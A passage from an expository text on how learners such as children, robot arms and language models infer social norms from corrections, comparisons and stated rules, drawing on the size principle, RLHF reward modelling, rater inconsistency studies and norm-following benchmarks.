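In one game, agents plant and eat berries of three colors. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone does better if they all plant the same one. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Groups with the classifier agreed on a color more often than groups without it, and they ate enough extra berries to more than make up for what they lost by being zapped. They didn't zap each other less often, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped.

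Some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned to label blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it. No agent was an unreliable teacher in the sense of misreporting the group's norm, because the norm was the pattern of punishment, which every agent had learned correctly.

Agents also zapped each other to get at berries, and these attacks were recorded as disapproval. A child who sees one sibling shove another over a toy has the same problem, because the shove may be meant to enforce a rule or just to get a rival out of the way.

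Two further tests used the second game, in which agents have to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those that saw everything. A child at home is closer to the agents with the partial view. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after a fixed period. When training continued, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once nearly everyone obeyed, the classifiers were trained on almost no violations and lost what they had learned about what the group punished.

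## From one correction to a general rule

Even a helper that trusts its host completely has to decide which situations her "no" covers. Suppose it is choosing between two rules, "don't clear while someone is eating" and "don't clear unless asked". It can distinguish 20 situations in which it might take a plate without being asked, and in four of them someone is still eating. The narrow rule forbids those four, and the broad rule forbids all 20. The host has objected in three different situations, and someone was eating in each, so her objections fit both rules.

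### The size principle

If the host's rule were the broad one, it would be odd that all three objections came from the same small corner of it. The size principle puts a number on this coincidence. If every violation of a rule is equally likely to draw the next correction, the probability of a particular series of n corrections is

P(corrections | rule) = (1 / size)^n

where size is the number of situations the rule forbids. For three corrections, that is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/20)³ = 1/8,000 under the broad one, so the evidence favors the narrow rule by 125 to 1. After a single correction it would have been 5 to 1.

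The helper then combines this with its earlier beliefs. If it had thought the broad rule ten times as likely before dinner, it would now favor the narrow one by 12.5 to 1. A single objection to clearing a finished plate would reverse that, because under the narrow rule the host would object only by mistake.

Without a prior belief of this kind, the size principle favors rules that are too narrow. A rule that forbids only the three situations in which the host objected has a size of 3, so it is favored over "while someone is eating" by 64 to 27. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) repeat a warning from research on word learning that a learner who gives every logically possible rule the same starting probability will prefer the one that covers only its examples, and so will never generalize. The helper therefore has to start out expecting rules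 about things like eating and finishing, rather than arbitrary lists of occasions.

### When the host corrects only some violations

The figure of 125 to 1 also depends on the host being equally likely to object to any violation. Suppose she wants the helper never to clear unasked, but it bothers her most when someone is still eating. If she is four times as likely to object in those situations, then under the broad rule each of them has a 1 in 8 chance of being the one she corrects next, instead of 1 in 20.

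| How the host chooses what to correct | Evidence for the narrow rule after one correction | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation is equally likely to draw an objection | 5 to 1 | 125 to 1 |
| She is four times as likely to object while someone is eating | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| She objects only while someone is eating | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, her corrections are no evidence about which rule she holds, since they would come from the same four situations whichever rule she held. A helper that began with even odds and assumed the first row applied would be 99% sure of the wrong rule after three corrections, and more corrections would make it surer. Parents press some rules much harder than others, so the corrections a child receives are unlikely to be an even sample either.

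The helper's habits affect the sample too, because the host can object only to things the helper does. If it reaches for plates only while people are eating, all her corrections will be about eating. It would learn more by asking about a case where the two rules differ, such as "He's finished, shall I take this one?" If she says, "Of course, you needn't ask," her answer rules out the broad rule.

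### How people judge the reach of a rule

People read many moral rules narrowly. A rule against stealing forbids taking other people's things, but few would say that it requires everyone to stop thefts. Psychologists call a rule act-based if it forbids causing an outcome but doesn't forbid allowing it. Some researchers trace such distinctions to emotion and others to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose that people could learn them through the size principle, which favors the narrowest rule that fits the examples. If every violation a child hears about involves someone causing harm, the principle favors the act-based rule over a broader one that also forbids allowing harm.

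In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle alone can't easily explain this. If there were as many ways to allow an outcome as to cause it, one example would favor the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. People must have already expected an act-based rule. They may be born with that expectation, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that they learn it, since most of the rules they encounter are act-based. Such a belief about what rules are generally like is called an overhypothesis. It lets a learner learn a lot from one correction, provided the new rule resembles the old ones.

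A learner also needs a default for acts that no rule covers. Nichols's *Rational rules* gives a similar account of how people come to accept a principle of liberty, which allows whatever nobody has forbidden. A helper that settled on the narrow rule and accepted this principle would clear plates freely in the other 16 situations.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people consider a group's size when judging whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 cartoon inhabitants. Most versions had two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then singled out four ribbon wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule." If the rule banned ribbons for everyone, picking four violators from that group would be a strong coincidence if it made up only a fifth of the island, but not much of one if it made up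 four fifths.

Adults were more likely to apply the rule to a ribbon wearer from the other group when the violators' group made up more of the population. The share who did so was 28% when the violators' group was 20% of the population, 39% when the groups were equal in size, and 48% when the violators' group was 80%. Both groups wore ribbons equally often in every version, so these results can't be explained by the automatic assumption that some psychologists argue people make, that a group's customs bind only its own members.

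The researchers then showed 120 children the 20% and 80% versions over video calls. Participants also judged a Zorg, a visitor to the island. The table leaves out answers that applied the rule to only one of the two outsiders.

| Who answered | Small group (20%): rule covers only that group | Small group: rule covers everyone | Large group (80%): rule covers only that group | Large group: rule covers everyone |
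|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5 and 6 | 8% | 62% | 15% | 58% |
| Ages 7 and 8 | 33% | 24% | 18% | 55% |
| Adults | 54% | 24% | 43% | 44% |

The older children, like the adults, were more likely to limit the rule to a group when the group was small. The younger children mostly applied it to everyone in both versions, although the rules they stated in their own words depended somewhat on group size. The percentages exclude the 22% of children's trials in which the child didn't apply the rule even to another member of the violators' group.

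Adults and children both generalized more broadly than the size principle predicts for a learner with no initial preference. After seeing four violators from the small group, such a learner would favor the narrow rule by 625 to 1 and would almost never extend the rule to the other group, but 28% of adults and 52% of children did. When the violators came from the large group, the predicted rate was 29%, and the actual rates were 48% for adults and 55% for children.

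Partington and colleagues suggest that people may assume rules apply to everyone until they learn otherwise. However, no single starting assumption fits both versions. If we treat the share of adults who chose each rule as a probability, the adults would need to have favored the broad rule beforehand by about 240 to 1 in the first version and only about 2 to 1 in the second. Perhaps they didn't treat the four violators as a random sample, which would be reasonable, since somebody had chosen whom to point out. The children were also judging strangers' behavior and were told explicitly that each example broke a rule, so they had more information than a child who has just heard "no" about her own behavior.

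### What a push teaches a robot arm

A person can correct a robot arm without words by pushing it. In work by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, an arm carries a cup along a planned path. It judges paths by a few features, such as the cup's height above the table and its tilt, and gives each feature a weight. A push bends the path, and the robot assumes that the person likes the bent path better. It then updates its weights:

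θ ← θ + α[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Φ is the list of the path's scores on each feature, θ is the list of weights, and α sets the size of the change. The robot replans the rest of its route with the new weights, so one push can change what it does in places where nobody touched it. In a simulation, a robot learned to keep coffee away from a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path where the person pushed needed more corrections and learned nothing about laptops.

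One push usually changes several features. Someone who presses the arm down to lower the cup may also tilt it by accident. If the push changes the height score by 0.4 and the tilt score by 0.1, the formula adjusts both weights, so the robot learns to tilt the cup as well as lower it. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second version that assumes each push is meant to correct one feature, and changes only the weight of the feature that moved most.

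When a simulated person's pushes tended to accidentally pull the cup toward their body, the person had to correct the first version during an average of 5.24 time steps and the second during 3.56. When the pushes were perfectly accurate, the two versions did equally well.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to follow a path the researchers had shown them. When the robot had both the height and the tilt wrong, changing one weight at a time brought it closer to the right weights. When only the height was wrong, that method protected the tilt better but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, the method made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what they had taught. But they didn't use significantly less time or force to make the corrections.

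People may also need several pushes to make one point. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that interprets a series of pushes together. People conveyed what they wanted better to this robot than to one that treated each push separately or one that learned only from the final path.

### Learning rules that people state

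Sometimes people state the rule directly. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a program that reads sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and "People often cry at funerals." The program extracts the behavior, the place if there is one, and either how acceptable the behavior is (obligatory, optional or impermissible) or how common it is. It stores acceptability and frequency separately, so it can learn both that stealing is impermissible and that people sometimes steal.

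The program tracks its uncertainty with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted. For each statement, the program assigns 0.9 of its belief to what the speaker said and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Each possible answer then gets a range, from the support for that answer to 1 minus the support for competing answers.

Suppose a bus driver says, "You may eat on the bus." The range for "eating is allowed" is 0.9 to 1. Then a friend says, "You should not eat on the bus." The two statements can't both be right, so the program discards that combination. This leaves 0.09 for the driver's answer, 0.09 for the friend's and 0.01 uncommitted. Rescaling by their total, 0.19, changes the range to 0.47 to 0.53. In Olson and Forbus's example, a second friend also forbids eating, a stranger recommends it and a sign permits it. "Optional" and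 "impermissible" both end up between 0.47 and 0.48.

The ranges are narrow because the program has received five statements, even though the speakers disagree. It gives the driver, who probably knows the bus company's rules, no more weight than the stranger. Estimates of each teacher's reliability could replace the fixed 0.9.

The theory could also handle some cases where nobody corrects a behavior. Olson and Forbus imagine a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. That is evidence that throwing shells is either obligatory or optional, and a learner can assign belief to the two possibilities together without dividing it between them. The program doesn't yet learn from such scenes.

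In tests, the program recognized all 100 sentences that stated a norm and wrongly found norms in four of 135 others, for an F1 score (a combined measure of both kinds of error) of 0.98. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had read, but those questions concerned the same behaviors and places as the sentences. The program combines statements only when both the behavior and the place match, so the speaker has to do any generalizing. For example, being told not to eat on the bus doesn't let it answer whether eating on a train is allowed.

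### Inferring rules from what others avoid

A newcomer can infer some rules before anyone objects, by noticing which opportunities others pass up. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates this with agents that eat apples and clean a river. The learner starts with 68 possible rules and assigns each a low probability. It assumes that the others want apples but also follow a shared set of rules. If an agent walks past apples it could have eaten, the learner raises the probability of a rule against eating them.

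The learner watched three agents that followed five of the rules. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the rules on average, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it inferred were real. That share had fallen from 47% a quarter of the way through, when the learner had found only 25% of the real rules.

Some of the invented rules were about situations that never arose. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so the learner never saw them move around when it was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Other invented rules were near copies of real ones, with a threshold of 40% dirt instead of 30%, for example. The learner updated each rule separately, so evidence for a real rule also counted in favor of its near copies. In the plate example, by contrast, evidence for one rule is evidence against the other.

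The learner also missed a real rule because it was hard to obey. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed. The learner's confidence in this rule averaged only 0.4 at the end. A correction would have helped, since a cleaner who complains about not being paid shows that the rule exists even when farmers break it. The simulations had no complaints or punishments, although Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their framework could include them.

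They also suggest that language models could supply the starting probabilities. A model trained on a lot of text about how people behave would assign a much lower probability to a ban on walking near dirty rivers than to a duty to pay for work.

### What a language model already knows

Language models can also supply the broader rule behind a correction. Suppose someone tells a robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" If the robot hears only about laptops, the size principle will lead it to favor a rule about laptops alone. But most people would want it to keep coffee away from phones as well, and a language model can infer that from a single sentence.

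*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee et al., 2026) presents FLEX, a system built around this idea. Like the arm that people pushed, a FLEX robot scores paths on weighted features, but a correction can change the list of features. The system takes the correction, the current list and a description of the task, and has a language model, GPT-4o, edit the list in three steps.

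1. ADD: if no feature captures the correction, the language model proposes one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to measure it.
2. GENERALIZE: the language model works out the intent behind the correction and widens features to match, so "laptop" becomes "electronics".
3. MASK: the language model checks each feature and removes any that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

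The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues tested FLEX in seven navigation scenarios, scoring paths from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. It scored lowest in the scenario that required only generalizing, but the three alternatives scored only 0.59 to 0.72 there. One alternative, which had GPT-4o rewrite the whole list at once, scored between 0.64 and 0.99 depending on the scenario.

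In another study, 12 people typed corrections to a simulated robot arm, five in a row per task. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the two other systems they tried. The researchers later combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended behavior by the end of the sequence.

But the researchers had told the participants which preferences to teach: keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from glass. Almost anyone would share these preferences, so a language model is likely to guess them correctly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. It also learns nothing about degree from a correction like "Stay even further away from the laptop," because it uses language only to decide which features matter.

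Many household rules are personal. Suppose a family wants each plate cleared as soon as its owner has finished, but the helper's language model was trained on a lot of etiquette advice that says to wait for the whole table. If the model starts out rating the family's rule 1,000 times less likely than the etiquette rule, and each correction favors the family's rule by 5 to 1, it takes five corrections for the family's rule to become the more likely one (5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125). If both rules had started out equally likely, one correction would be enough. In FLEX, the language model makes a yes-or-no decision at each step instead of tracking these odds, so repeated corrections don't add up in the same way.

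A model more capable than GPT-4o would probably generalize better about electronics, but it still couldn't infer this family's customs without being given them. It could, however, detect that families differ about when to clear plates, and request instructions.

Language models can also overgeneralize from corrections. *RLVF* (2024) found that existing methods for training a model on a user's short written feedback also changed its answers to unrelated requests. The paper proposes C3PO, which uses language models to generate examples of where the feedback does and doesn't apply, then trains the model to change its behavior only where it applies. This substantially reduced the problem. But because language models generate the examples, the examples would leave out a family's unusual exception unless someone had mentioned it.

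## How comparing texts differs from correcting on the spot

Language models pick up a good deal of etiquette from their training text. Developers then adjust the models' behavior, often by having people choose between pairs of answers. This is preference learning, and it is normally part of a longer process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The developers train the model on examples of good answers.
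2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Raters repeat this for many requests.
3. The developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score, r. They adjust it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

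The raters' work ends with the second step, and after that the reward model stands in for them. To fit it, developers usually use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the request is "A guest has put down her fork, but there's food on her plate. Should I take it?" Answer A, "Not yet, she may only be pausing," has a score of 1.5. Answer B, "Yes, that makes room for dessert," has a score of 0.5. The formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. If 95 out of 100 raters choose A, the scores are too close, and fitting moves them apart until they differ by log(95/5), or about 2.9. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula only approximates people's preferences but often works well.

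The 73% depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same figure. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that comparisons therefore can't determine the scores themselves. If both answers are rude, the rater picks the less rude one, and the data don't show that both were bad, whereas a host's "no" would.

The difference between two scores also reflects how many raters agree rather than how much they care. If 99 out of 100 prefer a neatly folded napkin to a crumpled one, the two scores are 4.6 apart. If they split 60 to 40 over whether to lie to a guest, the scores are only 0.4 apart. Parents' corrections give at least some information about how much a norm matters, since the American mothers described earlier insisted more firmly when a child had hurt someone.

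### Teaching the plate rule both ways

| | Comparing texts | Correcting on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A rater who usually has no part in the situation | Someone who is there, such as a parent, host or guest |
| Cost of the learner's mistake to the judge | None | A lost dinner, or an embarrassing moment |
| What the judge goes by | A description | The scene itself |
| Alternative to the act | The other answer on the screen | Whatever the teacher expected, which she may not mention |
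| Silence | Rare, since the task is to choose | Approval, tact, absence or inattention |
| Who chooses the cases | The developers, or the users whose requests they collect | The learner, by what it does, and the teacher, by what she notices |

(Training on chat users' reactions falls somewhere between the two columns.)

A developer can write down the three cases that would distinguish the five readings of "No, not yet", add two possible acts to each, and have 100 people choose between them. The helper at the table has to wait for those cases to come up. In two of them a guest is still eating, so the helper would also have to reach for her plate to find out whether the host minds.

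Raters read that a guest is "still eating" or "has finished", but a helper in the room has to work that out from a fork laid across a plate or a guest leaning back in her chair. The raters also apply their own etiquette, so the model learns the majority's rule even if this family follows a different one. And if the raters can choose only between clearing and waiting, their choices can't show that they would have preferred the helper to ask.

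The host's correction teaches her own rule and connects it to how the table looks, including details nobody would have thought to write down. It teaches nothing about other households or about violations she is too polite to mention.

Another large advantage of comparing texts is that a bad answer harms no one. Developers can have people judge acts that no helper should try, such as carrying hot oil past a toddler. They can also ask as many people as they can afford. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98% of the time. A family has only a few people to ask, and they share the same habits.

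Ratings also stay on file, so developers can check them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch raters whose standards drift. It also warns that raters tend to favor answers that are long, or fluent but wrong, and suggests controlling for length and checking facts. Nobody audits a host's corrections, and she can't replay the moment when the helper took the plate.

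### How far raters agree

As with Advise, more labels help only if the mistakes are independent. The calculation for 25 raters also assumes that each rater already has an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by looking in two public datasets for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a request was, from 0 to 100.

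In PRISM, the same person scored nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings of requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

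These errors don't simply cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Part of the gap in scores may be arithmetic, since someone who gives almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether leaving out the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model. Their data are scores rather than choices between two answers, and they expect people to be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

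A rater who disagrees with the others may just be following a different rule, like the grandmother at the family table, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of pooling such judgments into one score. Researchers often can't tell afterwards why a rater disagreed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets typically contain the request, the two answers and the choice. That isn't enough to distinguish a tired rater from one with a different standard.

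People agree more about which acts would be acceptable than about which one is best. In *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of judgment in everyday scenes, people watched short first-person videos and wrote down what the person with the camera could reasonably do next. On 20 clips that two people labeled independently, agreement was 0.81 for the list of reasonable acts, 0.91 for the reasons, and 0.61 for the single best act. A rater who has to pick between two reasonable acts is making the kind of choice these people agreed on least.

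### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that a machine can interpret comparisons, corrections and demonstrations in the same way. In their framework, anyone who gives feedback is choosing from a set of options, and is more likely to choose an option the better the behavior it stands for:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(k)))

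C is the set of options, c is the one the person chose, and the sum runs over every option k in C. A push or a word has no reward of its own, so ψ maps each option to something the robot could do, and r is the reward for doing it. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and she makes fewer mistakes as β increases. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

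| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors on offer | Itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | Itself |
| Push on a robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off, or doing nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or blame | Praise, or blame | What the robot did, or what she had expected |

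Suppose the helper is unsure whether the host would rather it waited or asked. If she prefers waiting, waiting is worth 2 to her, asking 1 and clearing 0. If she prefers asking, the values of waiting and asking swap. With β = 1, her feedback would change the helper's odds as follows.

| What the host does | Probability if she prefers waiting | Probability if she prefers asking | Evidence for waiting |
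|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "wait" over "clear" on a form | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Says "Wait" when she could have said "Ask" or "Clear" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Says "No" after the helper clears | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 to 1 |

The spoken "Wait" is stronger evidence than the form because she could have said "Ask" and didn't. A helper can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. They add that people also choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it has probably seen a problem that a correction wouldn't fix.

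The main objection is that real teachers don't choose in this way. The odds of 2.7 to 1 depend on the host having thought of asking. If she didn't, her "Wait" is no stronger evidence than the tick on the form. The framework also counts doing nothing as a decision to let the robot carry on, although the host may be in the kitchen. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a machine may guess the options wrongly and then learn a worse reward function. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could learn a reward function worse than one a designer would have written by hand.

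Under the formula, serious mistakes are also less likely than trivial ones, and wording has no effect on how likely either is. But the rater who gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0 made an enormous mistake about a serious matter, apparently because of the wording. A single β also cannot represent raters who lean toward leniency. One could add a separate setting for each rater and each question, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a more elaborate model of noise would still lump together people who have no opinion and people whose opinion depends on the wording. They would leave out the answers of people with no opinion, and improve the question when the wording affects people's answers.

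### Norms in words and norms in a scene

The language model learns from raters' judgments of written descriptions. A household robot has to recognize the same situations through a camera, and several recent tests suggest that a model that judges well in text doesn't reliably judge well from visual input.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave models the same dilemmas as text, as a caption the model had written for a picture, and as the picture itself. In text, LLaMA-3.2-90B would sacrifice people with a probability of about 0.1 when ten would die to save one, and 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With the picture, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of how many people would die or be saved. Most models responded to captions much as they did to text, so the extra detail wasn't what changed their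 decisions. The pictures looked like scenes from a video game, and the six models were fairly small or old. A larger version of one model was more consistent than a smaller one.

In *ABHBench* (2026), nine of 12 models decided differently about sacrificing an android for information when the dilemma came with pictures and a longer story instead of text alone. Because the story changed too, the pictures may not explain the whole difference.

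These are life-and-death dilemmas. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers everyday norms, with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the person in a first-person video should do next and why. People got 92.4% right, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 53.7%. The researchers also tried replacing the video with a written description or removing it.

| Model | Question only | With a written description | With the video |
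|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |

Choosing the same option every time would have scored up to 25.3%. Here the models did worse with written descriptions than with pictures, but another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions and may have left out important details. Rezaei and colleagues attribute most of the errors to poor reasoning about norms rather than to misreading the scene.

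Some of the errors may come from the questions. *Act2See* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.7% on a verified subset of *EgoNormia* and 47.2% on the original set. The annotators who reviewed *EgoNormia*'s answers for *NoRA* often disagreed with them. In one clip of somebody mowing a lawn, the *EgoNormia* answer was to rake up the clippings, but the annotators thought the person should first finish the strip.

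The *NoRA* test has no multiple-choice options, so models have to generate the acts themselves. The 12 models were usually best at listing relevant facts and worst at finding the range of reasonable acts. Their scores depend on overlap with one set of annotations and are weak evidence of absolute ability. Three people who took a short version averaged 0.257 on matching the chosen acts, lower than any of the 12 models scored on the full set.

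Models can also mistake what is happening for what they should do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added a fifth option to multiple-choice questions of this kind. Models chose this option about 10% of the time when it was a random act. When it was an act visible in the video, they chose it 35% of the time in one comparison and 52% in another.

The clearest evidence that describing a norm helps models follow it comes from *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on ordinary errands in 550 simulated first-person scenes. Each errand could be done politely or rudely, and the instructions didn't mention the norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together completed 67.4% of the errands but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the researchers stated the norm, compliance rose to 63.8%. For the norm of staying out of private rooms, it rose from 0.7% to 71.3%.

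They then tried different kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro alone.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Norm followed | Errand completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 77.6% |
| General norms from a database | 24.5% | 83.6% |
| A person's description of the relevant objects and where they are | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 74.9% |

The description helped nearly as much as stating the rule, even though it included no norm. The model had evidently learned most of these norms but didn't connect them with what was in front of it. The people who wrote the descriptions made that connection by choosing which objects to mention. A developer who writes "she is still eating" in a request for raters does much the same. Some of the expected behavior is also debatable. No model washed a used dish without a hint, for example, but some people would be content with a robot that did only what they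 asked.

In all of these tests, the model could have learned the norm beforehand. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn an unfamiliar norm from other people's objections. A newcomer runs errands in a simulated café or shop with hidden, arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by or how the line should bend. Anyone who breaks a rule immediately gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to run new errands without breaking the rules.

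Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. The best human result for each rule averaged 88%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7% of the trials, so it could follow most of the rules but often failed to discover them.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other characters' violations, and almost nothing from watching characters obey the rule. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. The other characters broke this imaginary rule 173 times without getting an X, but the model gave it up only when it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

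Learning at a dinner would be harder, because the host doesn't object to every violation and never marks one with an X. Training a small model on some of the rules raised its success on similar new rules from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from what others did. A helper with the same limitation could repeatedly hear another helper told "No, not yet" and still reach for the next plate too early.

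## What language models learn from their users' reactions

A chat user asks a language model whether water is wet and tells it to answer YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." This is an immediate correction, like the host's "No, not yet," but it arrives as text, so the model doesn't need a camera to recognize the situation.

Users give a lot of feedback of this kind. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free use of a GPT chatbot. In 30 of the 34, the second message contained feedback on the first answer. Users seldom praised the answer. More often, they rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to fix it or asked for something it had left out.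 But this feedback is hard to find automatically. When GPT-4o-mini searched fully labeled conversations, it caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

### Comparing an answer with and without the complaint

A developer could have another model turn each complaint into a score. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the score. Their method is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model to behave as it would if it had more information. After the user replies, the method gives the same model the original request again, this time with the reply attached as a hint. It then calculates how likely each word of the old answer would have been with the hint in view, and compares that with how likely the word was without it:

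A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, y_i is the i-th token of the answer (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), and y_<i is the sequence of tokens before it. Suppose the model's probabilities for the first three tokens of its answer about water were as follows.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | A |
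|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The comma has the most negative A, because the answer should have stopped there, and "YES" has a slightly positive one. Training makes tokens with a negative A less likely and those with a positive A more likely. The update is the same as COACH's, with A in place of the teacher's score, so a single complaint produces a separate score for every token.

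The method depends on the model understanding the complaint. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email in a more formal tone, and informal words such as "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" get large negative values. In another, the user changes the subject and asks for 27 times 4. The values are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from a message that wasn't about its answer.

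Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 user replies. They took the conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. They also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | After feedback-rich chats | After random chats |
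|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers a judge model prefers to a reference) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and they nearly disappear when nobody selects the conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. The improvement can't have come from imitating the models' answers in the conversations, many of them written by older models. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B simply to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

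### The dispute over what feedback is worth

Liu and colleagues had reached a less hopeful conclusion a year earlier. They collected answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write better ones, either from the user's request alone or with the original answer and the complaint as well. They trained two small models on 20,000 of the new answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has 500 longer, more complex requests. These are the scores after training on WildChat.

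| | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

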